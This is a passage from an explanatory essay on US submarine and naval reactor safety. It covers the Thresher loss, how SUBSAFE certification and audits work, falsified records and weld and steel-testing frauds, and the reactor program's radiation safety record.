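A substandard joint would not necessarily fail soon, either. Suppose 400 bad joints each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any deep dive. At least one would then fail on about a third of all dives, and Thresher would have been extremely lucky to make 40 without a joint failing. Either the chance per joint was much smaller, or something had been weakened by the shock tests or shipyard work after most of those dives.

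Letting the boat sail was still unjustified. The inspectors had found a serious problem in the few joints they examined, so the sensible next step was to examine more. According to Houston, the new test was experimental and poorly understood, so the shipyard did not have to repair a joint that failed it if the joint looked sound and the pipe system passed its ordinary tests.

### Which came first, the flood or the scram?

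Bruce Rule, who worked on the evidence in 1963, thinks the Navy's account is wrong. He was the analysis officer at the center in Norfolk, Virginia, that evaluated recordings from SOSUS, the Navy's network of seafloor microphones. He testified to the court of inquiry and then spent 42 years as the lead acoustic analyst for naval intelligence.

In a letter published by NavSource, a naval history site, Rule says the frequency of Thresher's main electrical supply became unstable for two minutes. At 9:11 the supply failed and stopped the reactor's coolant pumps, which caused an immediate emergency shutdown of the reactor. The crew could not restart it quickly, ice blocked the flow of air to the ballast tanks, and the hull collapsed at 9:18:24 at a depth of 2,400 feet. Rule says there was no flooding before the collapse.

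Rule's accounts don't entirely agree. The publisher's summary of his *Why the USS Thresher (SSN 593) Was Lost* puts the scram at 9:09 and blames the crew for not correcting the boat's weight. Deep water squeezes a hull slightly, so the boat displaces less water and loses buoyancy unless the crew pumps some water out to compensate.

Both sides accept that the coolant pumps stopped, but they disagree about why. The court inferred the scram from the pumps stopping. An electrical failure fits Rule's account, but it also fits the Navy's, because seawater on a switchboard could have caused it. Rule therefore has to show that there was no flood, which is harder than showing that there was an electrical failure.

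The court's hose test supports his argument a little. A jet of water at that pressure is extremely loud, so microphones that could pick up the pumps might have picked it up too. However, the steady hum of a pump is much easier to detect at long range than a roar spread across many frequencies.

The most direct evidence for flooding comes from Zeb Alford, who prepared the Navy's presentation on the accident to Congress and listened to recordings of the underwater telephone. In Schultz and Nodeen's *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of recollections for the fiftieth anniversary, he remembers the captain reporting "flooding in the engine room." This would nearly settle the question if he is right, but he was recalling it almost half a century later, and the official accounts include only the message about a minor difficulty.

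The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* offers a middle position. It suggests that trouble with the stern planes, the fins that control the boat's angle, had already made the crew stop. The boat began to sink, and the crew may have been dealing with heavy leaks, but not a major flood, when the electrical supply became unstable. They blew air into the tanks for 90 seconds before the coolant pumps stopped. This account explains more of the recorded sounds than a single burst pipe does, but it requires more failures.

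Secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. SOSUS was highly classified in 1963, and it did not come up in the court's open sessions or the congressional hearings, according to a Navy Times article reproduced by IUSSCAA, an association of people who worked on undersea surveillance. When Rule and the naval analyst Norman Polmar made their case publicly in 2013, The Day's *Experts* reported that the Navy still blamed a broken pipe.

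James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, later sued for the records, and the Navy began releasing them in batches in September 2020. The first 300 pages show that the court questioned the shipyard's quality assurance superintendent, several inspectors and the engineer in charge of flexible pipe connections. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy removed important parts of Rule's analysis, including his finding that the pumps ran at fast speed until they stopped at 9:11. Readers therefore still can't fully check either account.

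The court was more cautious than some later summaries of its work. It warned that people could stretch conjecture until it "become[s] accepted as fact," and listed other possible sources of flooding, including hidden shock damage, a flexible hose and a faulty casting. Sullivan told Congress that nobody knows the exact cause.

Within weeks, without waiting to be certain what had happened, NR revised its emergency procedures so that some steam valves could stay open, letting the crew use the energy already in the plant. One submariner says the leftover steam could give three to five minutes of propulsion after a scram. NR also developed a faster way to restart the reactor, called fast recovery startup. These changes would help whether the flood or the scram came first.

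The loss of Thresher also revealed a weakness in NR's arrangement before 1963. Rickover had held his own part of the boat to a stricter standard, insisting on welded joints in the reactor compartment while other seawater piping had brazed ones. But his operating rules gave great weight to protecting the reactor, even though the boat needed the reactor's power to survive. An office can therefore manage its own hazard very carefully and still make another one worse.

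### From an accident to a certificate

The court described shortcomings in design, workmanship and inspection, and concluded that they "can be blamed on no individual or individuals." Rickover disagreed. He said at the hearings on Thresher that nobody is responsible unless you can point to the person, a statement Bowman read to Congress 40 years later. SUBSAFE partly resolves this disagreement by requiring people to sign for their work.

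Sources disagree about who deserves credit for SUBSAFE. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson 2011), a textbook by an MIT safety engineer, says that Rickover gathered his staff after the accident and ordered them to design the program. Other sources credit the Bureau of Ships, the forerunner of NAVSEA. Its head set up a submarine safety task group, and the bureau issued the first certification rules in a letter on December 20, 1963. If they are right, SUBSAFE came mainly from the ordinary ship-design organization, not the reactor program.

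The Navy replaced brazed seawater joints with welded ones, fitted emergency controls for closing hull openings, and built new blow systems that had to work at every depth. These repairs were expensive. An officer who supervised the work on USS Plunger remembers a 25-month overhaul that cost more than $125 million. He also recalls estimates that the brazing had joined far less than half of a typical joint's circumference.

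Some of the new equipment was dangerous until people learned to use it. USS Trigger practiced emergency ascents in September 1964, and on the last one, from 300 feet, it rolled about 70 degrees as it surfaced. A sailor aboard thought the system, which was meant to prevent another loss like Thresher's, had almost sunk the submarine.

The certification rules changed 37 times in their first 11 years, and the Navy collected them in a manual in 1974. Their purpose has stayed narrow. Leveson thinks this makes the program practical, because people accept very strict rules more readily if the rules cover only a few things. The narrow purpose also means that a certified submarine can still have another kind of disaster, such as the 1988 fire aboard USS Bonefish that killed three sailors.

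### Drawing the boundary

Each class of submarine has boundary books, with diagrams of everything that falls under SUBSAFE. A worker about to replace a valve can look up whether the strict rules apply to it.

SUBSAFE therefore depends on putting the boundary in the right place. In May 2002 the research submarine USS Dolphin was charging its battery on the surface in rough seas when it began taking on water. Flooding and fires forced all 43 people into the sea, where rescuers picked them up. Sullivan estimated that the boat had been about two minutes from losing its buoyancy.

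Dolphin had unusual features that drained water from the structure around its main hatch. Over more than 35 years, temporary alterations had weakened some of the boat's protections, and people had forgotten why certain features mattered. Responsibility was also partly split between a research office and the Pacific submarine force. The SUBSAFE boundary had left out the drainage features, and paperwork for the items inside it could not have made up for that omission. Afterwards the Navy moved the boundary to include the drainage features.

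On Virginia-class submarines, software does much of the steering and diving, so the Navy wrote a separate certification manual for it, modeled on SUBSAFE but with its own certification boundary. NASA's first report on its exchange with the Navy, in 2002, describes ten rules for software that controls critical functions. The overriding rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

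### Evidence for one pipe

SUBSAFE certifies design, material, fabrication and testing. All four apply, for example, to a short section of seawater pipe with a valve that the shipyard will weld to it.

The drawings must meet the technical requirements, which often specify how to do the work as well as the result. The yard must then show that it has the right metal. Inspectors check the material when it arrives, and the yard controls its marking, storage and handling until installation. According to NAVSEA, the Navy can trace material back through smelting to the mine.

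For fabrication, the yard needs a qualified welding procedure, a welder who has trained and passed a test in that procedure, and calibrated measuring instruments. It tests the weld without damaging it, for example with X-rays, and then tests the assembled system under pressure. For some components, it also tests sample pieces until they break.

Each step produces objective quality evidence (OQE), which the Navy defines as any statement of fact, in numbers or words, about the quality of a product or service, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. A welder's signed record and an X-ray both qualify, but a foreman's assurance that the welder is the best in the yard does not.

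If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the weld, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done," as Sullivan put it. This can mean redoing a good weld. Under this rule, nobody would have needed to estimate how many of Thresher's 3,000 joints were bad, because each joint without adequate evidence would have counted against certification until somebody tested or replaced it.

SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of many smaller failures, because, according to Leveson, such estimates usually can't be verified. That seems sensible for a weld, which an inspector can measure directly. The drawback is that objective quality evidence (OQE) shows only that the yard met a requirement, not that the requirement was strict enough, and a signed record is no use if the signer lied.

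### Before and after the first dive

A new submarine takes about five years to build. It then reaches unrestricted service in roughly these steps:

1. The construction contract makes the SUBSAFE requirements binding on the builder.
2. As the work proceeds, the builder collects OQE, and independent reviewers check it.
3. The builder and the Navy office that supervises the yard both state formally that the work complies.
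4. The supervising office audits each section of the boat as it nears completion. Headquarters then does its own audits, the last of them typically four to six weeks before the crew takes charge. Auditors write up each problem on a card, and the yard must deal with the serious ones before the boat can proceed.
5. The crew operates the boat by itself at the pier, without outside contact, in an exercise called fast cruise. The program manager also has to present the evidence to a senior official, who decides whether the boat may go to sea.
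6. The boat goes through sea trials, which test its abilities in small steps.
7. A second review considers the results before the Navy authorizes unrestricted operations.

The last steps, from the start of fast cruise to delivery, usually take about three months. Thresher was lost during the equivalent of step 6. Under today's rules, its joints would have had to pass the earlier steps first.

NASA found that only approved organizations may do SUBSAFE work. Jess Schrum, a former head of the SUBSAFE office, says the official list of these organizations dates from 1996 and closed a major gap, because Electric Boat had been contracting some work through a different Navy office to escape SUBSAFE oversight. This is one official's recollection, but it shows why a strict standard also needs a rule about who must follow it.

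### Keeping a submarine certified

Re-entry control tracks later work inside the SUBSAFE boundary, because unreported changes could soon make a submarine's certificate unreliable. It begins during construction, once a component has had its first pre-test inspection.

Before the crew of a certified boat repairs the valve, someone must authorize the job and specify the standard the repair must meet. The people who do the work and the tests sign for what they did. Someone independent reviews the records, and the job stays open until the records are complete. The repaired valve then has the same kind of evidence behind it as a new one.

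Parts also deteriorate when nobody works on them. The Navy therefore issues maintenance cards that specify when and how to inspect critical equipment, and what result is acceptable. The crew can do some inspections, but others need a shipyard. If a boat misses an inspection, the Navy can forbid it to submerge unless NAVSEA grants a waiver. Leveson traces the cards to 1969, when the Navy wanted to postpone an overhaul of USS Queenfish and keep it operating for an extra year. The cards have since become one of SUBSAFE's main protections against deterioration.

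After a serious problem, the organization involved has 24 hours to send headquarters a first report with the apparent causes. Portsmouth held about 140 critiques a year of non-nuclear problems. Its union agreement barred managers from using the results to discipline workers, although a worker could be disciplined for hiding a mistake. The agreement protected workers more clearly than anything NASA or GAO described at NR.

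### Two kinds of audit

A certification audit examines one submarine. Auditors review a planned sample of its OQE and inspect some of the installed equipment. After a major overhaul, they also trace at least three critical components through all their records. Headquarters does these audits for overhauls longer than six months and leaves shorter jobs to local auditors.

If one component in 20 had a faulty record, a random sample of three would include a faulty one only about 14 percent of the time. Auditors also take a broader sample and deliberately choose important parts, so their chances of finding one are better. Even so, the audit mainly tests the quality of the yard's own inspections and cannot replace them.

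A functional audit examines an organization, such as a shipyard, an engineering office or NAVSEA headquarters. Auditors read its procedures and watch people work. Before 1986 the Navy audited only individual ships, so it could find bad welds without investigating why the yard kept making them. It now also audits the organizations, including senior management, every two years.

A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, and about 80 percent come from other places that do SUBSAFE work. They can recognize shortcuts, and they take good ideas back to their own workplaces, but they may also go easy on colleagues who will audit them next year. To limit arguments, auditors can report a finding only if it identifies a clear violation of a requirement. They must call anything else a suggested improvement. This rule makes the audits fair, but an auditor who thinks the requirement itself is wrong has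 to raise that outside the audit.

### Three offices that can each say no

SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties, an arrangement that Leveson calls the cornerstone of the program and people in the program call the three-legged stool. The program manager may choose only among designs that the technical authority has approved, and the safety office, NAVSEA 07Q, checks that both follow the rules. Any of the three can stop a certification.

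Suppose the yard finds that a pipe's wall is slightly thinner than the drawing requires. The program manager cannot accept this non-conformance alone. An engineer with formal authority over that subject must assess the risk, discuss it with the program manager and the safety office, and either reject the pipe or approve a waiver or deviation. The approval becomes part of the boat's permanent record. NAVSEA lets some local offices settle small departures within written limits, but it treats every departure as an exception.

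The best test of such a system is whether it holds up when someone powerful is pressing for the submarine. Robert Frick was in charge of certifying USS Seawolf, a 1990s attack submarine named after the earlier sodium-cooled boat. He recalls that the secretary of the navy threatened to fire him and others because the ship might be late. At the certification meeting, nearly everyone told Frick the boat was ready. He then asked the safety office's representative, who ignored the stares and said it was not.

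Frick's story is the clearest evidence that the veto is real, although he doesn't say what was wrong or how long the delay lasted. It also shows that the veto depends on the people involved, since Frick could have run the meeting so that it was embarrassing to stand by an objection, but he chose to ask for the objection.

The three offices are not completely independent. In 2002 one admiral ran both the office that bought new submarines and the directorate that supported those in service, and the safety office was part of that directorate. NASA nevertheless judged the safety office independent of the program managers. But safety officials who wanted promotion would have known that the admiral above them was also responsible for delivering ships.

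NR's safety section has no veto. A safety official there who is right has to persuade the director, whereas under SUBSAFE he only has to keep withholding his approval. This difference matters most when one person is both determined and wrong.

Vetoes also delay some safe submarines. Suppose each of three offices wrongly approves one unsafe submarine in 10 and wrongly objects to one safe submarine in 10. If they judge independently, all three will approve an unsafe submarine only once in 1,000 times, but at least one will object to a safe submarine 27 percent of the time. Unsafe submarines would be approved much more often if all three offices relied on the same false record. The Navy can tolerate the rate of wrongful objections because it can usually accept a submarine late.

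Whether reviewers should have a veto also depends on the kind of decision. SUBSAFE's safety office mostly checks whether work meets a written requirement and whether there is evidence that it does. Those questions often have a definite answer, which limits the power a veto gives the office. NR's engineers more often have to decide what the requirement should be. Someone has to make that choice, and if every reviewer had a veto, a known problem could go unfixed while they argued. The stronger arrangement would probably give a safety office a veto over compliance and make one person responsible for the design.

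### Why Leveson thinks it works

Leveson cites SUBSAFE as a counterexample to the idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems. Besides the separation of powers and OQE, she credits clear written requirements, audits that people treat as a chance to learn, and managers who refuse to compromise when a program is late. She also stresses that SUBSAFE depends on written procedures rather than anyone's personality. NR under Rickover, by contrast, relied heavily on his.

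Training reminds staff why the rules exist. Every year, headquarters staff from apprentices to admirals watch a video about Thresher and hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Leveson repeats an admiral's story that skeptical visitors from NASA picked a sailor at random and asked him about SUBSAFE, and that the sailor described it completely and correctly.

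Her other example is USS San Francisco, which hit an underwater mountain in January 2005. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held and the emergency blow system worked. The boat returned to port under its own power. This is good evidence that the certified parts worked in a real emergency, though a strong hull design was also partly responsible for the boat's survival.

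Leveson calls her reasons hypotheses, and it is hard to say which of them matter because SUBSAFE introduced better welds, new blow systems, audits and training at around the same time. She also relied on insiders and thanks three of them for their help, including Al Ford, who Frick thinks was probably the man who said no to Seawolf. Ford would have known the program extremely well, but he was not a detached critic.

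She does think the method could work outside the armed forces. About 40,000 people worked in the program when she wrote, a large share of them for private contractors. They all met the same requirements, so SUBSAFE can work across several organizations, as long as the customer can refuse the product.

SUBSAFE's leaders told Leveson that their biggest challenges were ignorance, arrogance and complacency. Ignorance can grow because people leave. By 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year. It later hired 1,000, but in 2003 Sullivan still worried about having enough skilled people to oversee the work. Arrogance here means claiming knowledge that the facts don't support, as someone might after a pipe passes its ordinary tests.

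Complacency is the hardest problem to fight, because success encourages it. After 20 years without losing a certified submarine, a missing signature can start to look like a clerical matter. Reviews that the Navy began in 1984 found that people in the program had come to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements.

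## False records and slipping standards

The Navy ordered the SUBSAFE reviews of 1984 to 1986 without waiting for a submarine to sink. The reviewers mostly found that standards had slipped among people who still believed in the program. Later cases in both programs involved false records, which are harder to catch because the paperwork looks right.

### When a requirement becomes a goal

In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole SUBSAFE program to make sure that people were still following its rules. Sullivan told Congress that NAVSEA made the safety office an independent organization in September 1985. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and a series of incidents and breakdowns in SUBSAFE components raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior people experienced in submarine design, construction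 and maintenance to investigate. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent.

The reviewers found complacency, a habit of treating standards as goals, and a lax attitude toward configuration (keeping the drawings consistent with the parts actually on the boat).

Suppose a hull valve must close within 10 seconds, and one takes 11. If the limit is a requirement, someone has to fix the valve or ask an engineer to approve the departure, but a foreman who treats it as a goal may decide that 11 is close enough. The next valve takes 12 seconds, and he compares it with the last one instead of the drawing. This is normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone lying.

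The two lasting changes from this period were the safety office's independence and the audits of whole organizations, which began in 1986. For its first 22 years, SUBSAFE did not have the independent office that refused to certify Seawolf in the 1990s.

The timing fits an explanation that Sullivan, by then retired, gave in a 2019 lecture reported by McKnight. He said that after a couple of generations of managers, the people in charge have not lived through the disaster that produced the rules, so they become complacent and another disaster follows. An engineer who was 35 when Thresher sank was 56 in 1984 and probably close to retirement.

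In 1984 the Navy seems to have interrupted that cycle before a second disaster. It is hard to say how close the Navy came to one, because Sullivan did not describe the incidents that worried the reviewers.

### A month of invented readings

In 2007 sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton stopped making a required daily check on the reactor and filled in the records anyway. Fox News reported that they had skipped the analysis of the reactor's chemical and radiological properties for more than a month. Crews monitor the cooling water because the wrong chemistry corrodes metal, and a rise in radioactivity can be an early sign of damaged fuel. Daily samples are mainly for detecting slow trends, so one missed sample matters little, but a month of invented results could hide a trend.

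The captain did not notice, but his superiors did during a routine review. The Navy relieved him of command that October and said the submarine had never operated unsafely, according to the Associated Press' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after lapses* (2007). Without genuine samples from those weeks, the Navy presumably relied on other instruments and on samples from before and after the gap.

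Hampton is the clearest case of the regime's own checks exposing a false record, and they did so fairly quickly. Sailors already had a slang word, gundecking, for recording work they had not done, so the practice was not new.

### Instructors who had the answers

Cheating on an examination also produces a false record of what a person knows. In 2010 the Navy found that sailors on another attack submarine, USS Memphis, had cheated on nuclear qualification tests. Some had emailed answers to one another or taken tests without a supervisor in the room. The Navy disciplined about a tenth of the crew and relieved the captain. It is less clear how long the cheating had gone on or who first reported it.

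A larger case came to light in February 2014 at the Charleston training site. Senior enlisted instructors had been sharing the answers to the written exam for the engineering watch supervisor, who oversees the enlisted operators on a shift. A sailor who was offered the answers refused them and told his superiors. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and investigators had traced the cheating back to at least 2007.

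The instructors may still have been able to run a reactor, since they also had to stand supervised watches and answer questions face to face. But an examination cannot reveal weak candidates if they already have the answers, and during those seven years a high pass rate would have looked like success. Instructors who had already qualified at sea may have seen the test as one more formality in a very long week. If so, they made the same kind of judgment as the foreman with the slow valve, although unlike him they knew to hide it.

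The sailor who reported the cheating did what NR trains its people to do, but dozens of his colleagues had not, even though they had all passed NR's selection and training.

### Thirty-two years of steel tests

The longest fraud was at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which cast high-strength steel for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines.

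The tests measured strength and toughness, which is the ability to take a blow without cracking. To test toughness, a laboratory typically swings a weighted hammer at a notched sample and measures how much energy the metal absorbs as it breaks. Thomas changed the recorded results when samples failed.

Bradken, which bought the foundry in 2008, learned of the fraud in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. He was a metallurgist in line to take over Thomas's job, according to Johnson (2020). Until then the Navy, the shipyards that used the castings, Bradken and the foundry's earlier owner had all missed it. The fraud was discovered more or less by chance, and it might have stayed hidden if Thomas had retired without training a successor.

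Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company later admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. It avoided prosecution on condition that it reformed its laboratory, and agreed to publish an account of its mistakes in a trade publication so that other contractors could learn from them.

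The warning was slow to reach other parts of the government. In April 2022, nearly two years after prosecutors announced the case, the Department of Energy instructed its sites to locate and evaluate any Bradken parts they might have (*Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications*, 2022).

Thomas received 30 months in prison. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego," because Thomas thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. According to news reports of her guilty plea, she had passed some of the steel because she thought it was stupid to test it at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Steel becomes more brittle both in the cold and under a sudden blow, so testing it at a temperature far below that of any water a submarine will meet is one way to leave a margin for a collision or an explosion.

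Thomas had in effect been granting her own waivers without telling anybody. She may have been partly right that the steel was good enough, since the Navy kept the submarines in service, with extra monitoring for some of the parts. But the Navy decided this only after about 50,000 hours of engineering work, or roughly 25 years of one person's time, and at a cost of nearly $14 million.

### A step that leaves no visible trace

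At Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two American yards that build nuclear submarines, the false assurance was about how welders had done their work. In September 2024 HII, the yard's owner, acknowledged that some welders had "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures." On October 3 Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro told Congress that the faulty welds affected an aircraft carrier and two submarines already in service, including USS Hyman G. Rickover. Air Force Times (2024) reported that the Navy was examining 23 more ships under construction or in maintenance.

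The yard's president, Jennifer Boykin, gave more detail that December. Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* that investigators had found that about two dozen of the yard's 1,700 welders had skipped a step. For some welds, the metal must be heated to a certain temperature before welding, and these welders had heated it too briefly or not at all. The investigations were complete, but the yard and the Navy had not yet decided how many welds needed repair.

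If thick, high-strength steel is cold when welding starts, it draws heat out of the weld very quickly. The metal can then become hard and brittle, and hydrogen trapped in it can cause cracks hours or days later, so a bad weld may look fine when the welder finishes. An inspector can test for cracks afterwards but cannot easily measure how warm the plate was when it was welded. The accuracy of the temperature record therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the person who filled it in.

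Other shipbuilders made the discovery, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), and Boykin said the yard had identified the welders through their own admissions and other internal reports. So people close to the work were again the source, this time helped by a company system for reporting problems.

The yard did not disclose how long the practice had lasted. But the carrier, USS George Washington, had left Newport News in May 2023, and Del Toro said he first heard of the problem on September 24, 2024. Some of the welds were therefore at least 16 months old by then, and they could have been much older, since the carrier's overhaul had begun in 2017.

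According to a Navy memo described in another Stars and Stripes article, the faulty work appeared to be intentional, while HII said it had found no malicious intent. Both could be true, because a welder who skips the heating to save half an hour breaks the rule on purpose without wanting to harm anyone. If his first hundred welds hold, he has some reason to think the step is unnecessary.

NAVSEA judged that the welds on the ships in service were not on parts that affected safety, so they may well have been outside the SUBSAFE boundary. It did so within about nine days of Del Toro learning of the problem. The yard's records of who made which weld probably made that speed possible. Even when one entry in a record is false, the rest can help investigators find the affected parts.

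The yard had searched for bad welds before, when Northrop Grumman still owned it. Fein reported that weak welds led the Navy to tie up the first three Virginia-class submarines, and that the investigation then spread to other submarines and to carriers. HII tells investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that suppliers "sometimes" deliver deficient goods despite its inspections and audits.

### What it costs to keep the standard

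People cut corners partly because keeping to the standard can mean losing the use of a submarine. USS Boise, an attack submarine that entered service in 1992, made its last deployment in 2015. It was due for an overhaul in fiscal 2016, but no shipyard had room, according to Army Recognition. The Navy requires periodic inspections of critical equipment even when no dock is free, and in 2017 Boise lost its certification to dive.

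USS Boise reached Newport News in June 2018. Military Times' *US Navy ends USS Boise submarine overhaul after price tag soars* reported that the overhaul, priced at $1.2 billion, did not begin until 2024. The Navy ended it on April 10, 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (2026) explains that the Navy wanted the skilled workers for new Virginia- and Columbia-class submarines and for the rest of the fleet.

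By then Boise had cost almost $800 million, and the yard had completed 22 percent of the scheduled work (Talcott, 2026, *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*). If the rest had cost as much per unit of work, the total would have been about $3.6 billion, though this estimate is crude because planning and materials make the early part of an overhaul more expensive. According to Army Recognition, an overhauled Boise could make 3 more deployments, compared with 15 for a new Virginia-class submarine.

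Boise was an extreme case of a common problem. In 2018 Congress's auditors estimated that over the previous decade the Navy had spent more than $1.5 billion supporting attack submarines that were waiting for a shipyard or delayed in one.

SUBSAFE isn't to blame for all of this. Its rules required inspections and repairs, but a shortage of docks and workers stretched the delay to a decade. NAVSEA could also have granted a waiver that let Boise dive for another year, without anyone falsifying records. The Navy left a working warship at the pier for so long, which suggests that it treats the requirement as binding, at least in peacetime. War would be a harder test, because keeping a submarine at the pier would then carry its own risks.

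The same shortage puts pressure on everyone else. A welder who knows the yard is years behind has more reason to skip a slow step, and a manager has more reason not to ask about it.

### A working regime or forgeable evidence?

A defender of the two programs can point out that all these cases came to light, that the Navy punished people and checked the affected ships, and that no submarine was lost as a result. On this view, the frauds are like the blown fuses in NR's event reports, small failures that a careful organization finds and corrects. The sailor at Charleston and the workers at Newport News also count as part of the regime, since people in it are told to speak up.

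The less comfortable reading is that a signature on a record doesn't prove that the material met the standard. At Tacoma, the records were in order even though much of the steel was substandard.

How long each fraud lasted and who ended it are better evidence of how well audits catch forgery than the number of frauds exposed, because nobody can count the ones still hidden. If audits work well, auditors should find most forgeries, and soon. The Hampton case fits that pattern. The fraud at Charleston lasted seven years and the one at Tacoma lasted 32, and both ended because a colleague noticed or refused to take part. People in the yard also brought the welds at Newport News to light.

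About 15 rounds of the Navy's two-yearly audits passed between 1986 and 2017, when the Bradken fraud came out. If each round had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the fraud, it would survive all 15 about 21 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance per round, it would survive only about 4 percent of the time. The real chance was therefore probably low, perhaps because the auditors seldom got as far as a supplier's laboratory. This rough calculation is somewhat unfair to the auditors, since Bradken stands out because its fraud lasted so long, and they may have stopped or deterred shorter frauds that never made the news.

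The cases differ most clearly in whether anyone could check the record against something its author did not control. An auditor who reads a forged test card sees a passing result, however carefully he traces it. If he sends spare metal from the same casting to another laboratory, the forger cannot change the result. About half of Thomas's castings had false results, so five chosen at random would have included at least one such casting 97 percent of the time. A few would have passed a second test by luck, but a modest program of independent retesting would very likely have exposed her within a year or two.

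That remedy doesn't work for every record. Nobody can take last month's water sample now, or measure a plate's temperature before welding once the weld is done. For records like these, the choices are to use an automatic instrument, have a second person watch, or trust the person who makes the record. The second person helps only if he is willing to report a colleague.

The most recent official review does not settle this question. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) examined three Virginia-class submarines and concluded that the Navy's oversight of SUBSAFE maintenance was effective. Some evidence supports that conclusion. In June 2023 a squadron rated the SUBSAFE program aboard USS New Hampshire below standards and listed six deficiencies, and the crew reported its corrections within the 15 or 60 days allowed.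 NAVSEA's audits of the office that manages attack submarines produced 15 recommendations in 2024 and 2025. By April 2026 the office had completed all but one, which concerned a failure to keep certain serialized records properly.

But the inspectors worked mainly from documents and interviews. They read four completed work packages from two of the submarines, and none from the third because it had gone to sea. They did not set out to repeat any tests, and they reviewed fleet maintenance, not foundries or new construction. Their review is good evidence that people follow the procedure for finding and closing faults, but they probably would have missed a convincing forgery in one of those packages.

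A regime can measure this weakness by planting false records and counting how many its auditors catch. In 2015, undercover American investigators ran a similar test at airports by trying to carry mock weapons and explosives through security. Screeners reportedly missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. No comparable figure for SUBSAFE seems to be public.

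## What the safety record shows and how much single ownership explains

None of the known frauds caused a reactor accident or sank a submarine. That clean record is the main reason people want to copy NR and SUBSAFE, but it is less conclusive than it looks, partly because serious accidents are rare even in less careful organizations. Some other programs with a single owner have done much worse.

### What counts as a reactor accident

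By 2003, Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year) without a reactor accident. The U.S. Navy has since raised that total to more than 7,700, across 273 reactors.

Officials word the claim in different ways. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) states on an archived page that there has never been a reactor accident and that no release of radioactivity has harmed people or the environment. Williams, who now heads NNSA, writes that no American vessel has had a reactor accident or release "that has harmed human health or the environment." Read strictly, his version allows for an accident that caused no such harm, and it doesn't cover reactors on land. Three Mile Island might also fit his wording on harm, since official studies found no detectable effect on public health even though about half the core melted.

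There is no sign that the looser wording hides an accident. GAO's auditors applied a stricter test to the prototypes in 1991, looking for fuel damage, and found none.

The Australian Submarine Agency's *Nuclear stewardship and waste* claims too much when it says that American and British naval reactors have run "without a single radiological incident." NR uses that term for its more serious radiological faults, and it has had enough of them to keep changing the definition. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) explains that as performance improved, the program began to count smaller and smaller faults as incidents. This keeps people's attention on small faults, but it means nobody can measure progress by comparing incident counts from 1975 and 2025.

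Mueller and his co-authors, who work for the program, therefore use an outside threshold. The Department of Energy appoints an accident investigation board when an event gives someone an external radiation dose of 10 rem or more. The federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. No event in the program's history has given anyone a dose as high as 10 rem.

The program's radiation exposure figures are more informative than a count of zero because they can show improvement. The combined exposure of everyone in the program in 2025 was about 2 percent of what it was in 1966, the worst year, even though the Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships in 2025 and about three times as many in overhaul. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

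The claim of no harm covers accidents and releases, not routine doses at work. Mueller and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 workers each received 1 rem over a career, about 4 would die of cancer as a result, in addition to the 2,000 who would die of it anyway. Sailors have averaged about 0.54 rem. If that average holds for all 158,000 operators the program has trained, the estimate implies about 34 extra deaths, compared with more than 30,000 from other cancers. The true number could be zero or about 50, and no study could detect so small a difference.

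The Department of Veterans Affairs pays compensation for some illnesses that veterans attribute to radiation from the program. The Navy considers the doses too low to justify any of these awards, and it may well be right about the science, since lifetime doses were at most 6 rem. But in 2023 it stopped adding new awards to its published table, so the table omits most of the recent ones. It lists 73 awards for the program's whole history, and the department made another 128 in 2025 alone.

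The environmental claim also needs some qualification. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety*, from the 1991 review, found adequate procedures, but also minor environmental and safety accidents and problems from past activities that needed continuous monitoring. According to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities*, NR still has to clean up contaminated soil and buildings at its land sites. Some of this cleanup is a normal part of closing old nuclear facilities.

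Outsiders have checked parts of the record. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, judged unreported accidents at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard extremely unlikely. State governments and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have monitored harbors, though the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program dates the EPA's latest survey reports to 2005. No outsider routinely inspects reactors at sea. Still, an accident that damaged fuel would be hard to keep secret for decades, because the crew would know and a shipyard would have to deal with the core.

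The two nuclear submarines that sank do not count against the reactor record. Nobody has found that Thresher's core melted, but its reactor shutdown may have contributed to the sinking. A sailor would probably count Thresher, even if an engineer assessing only the reactor's safety might not.

### What zero accidents can show

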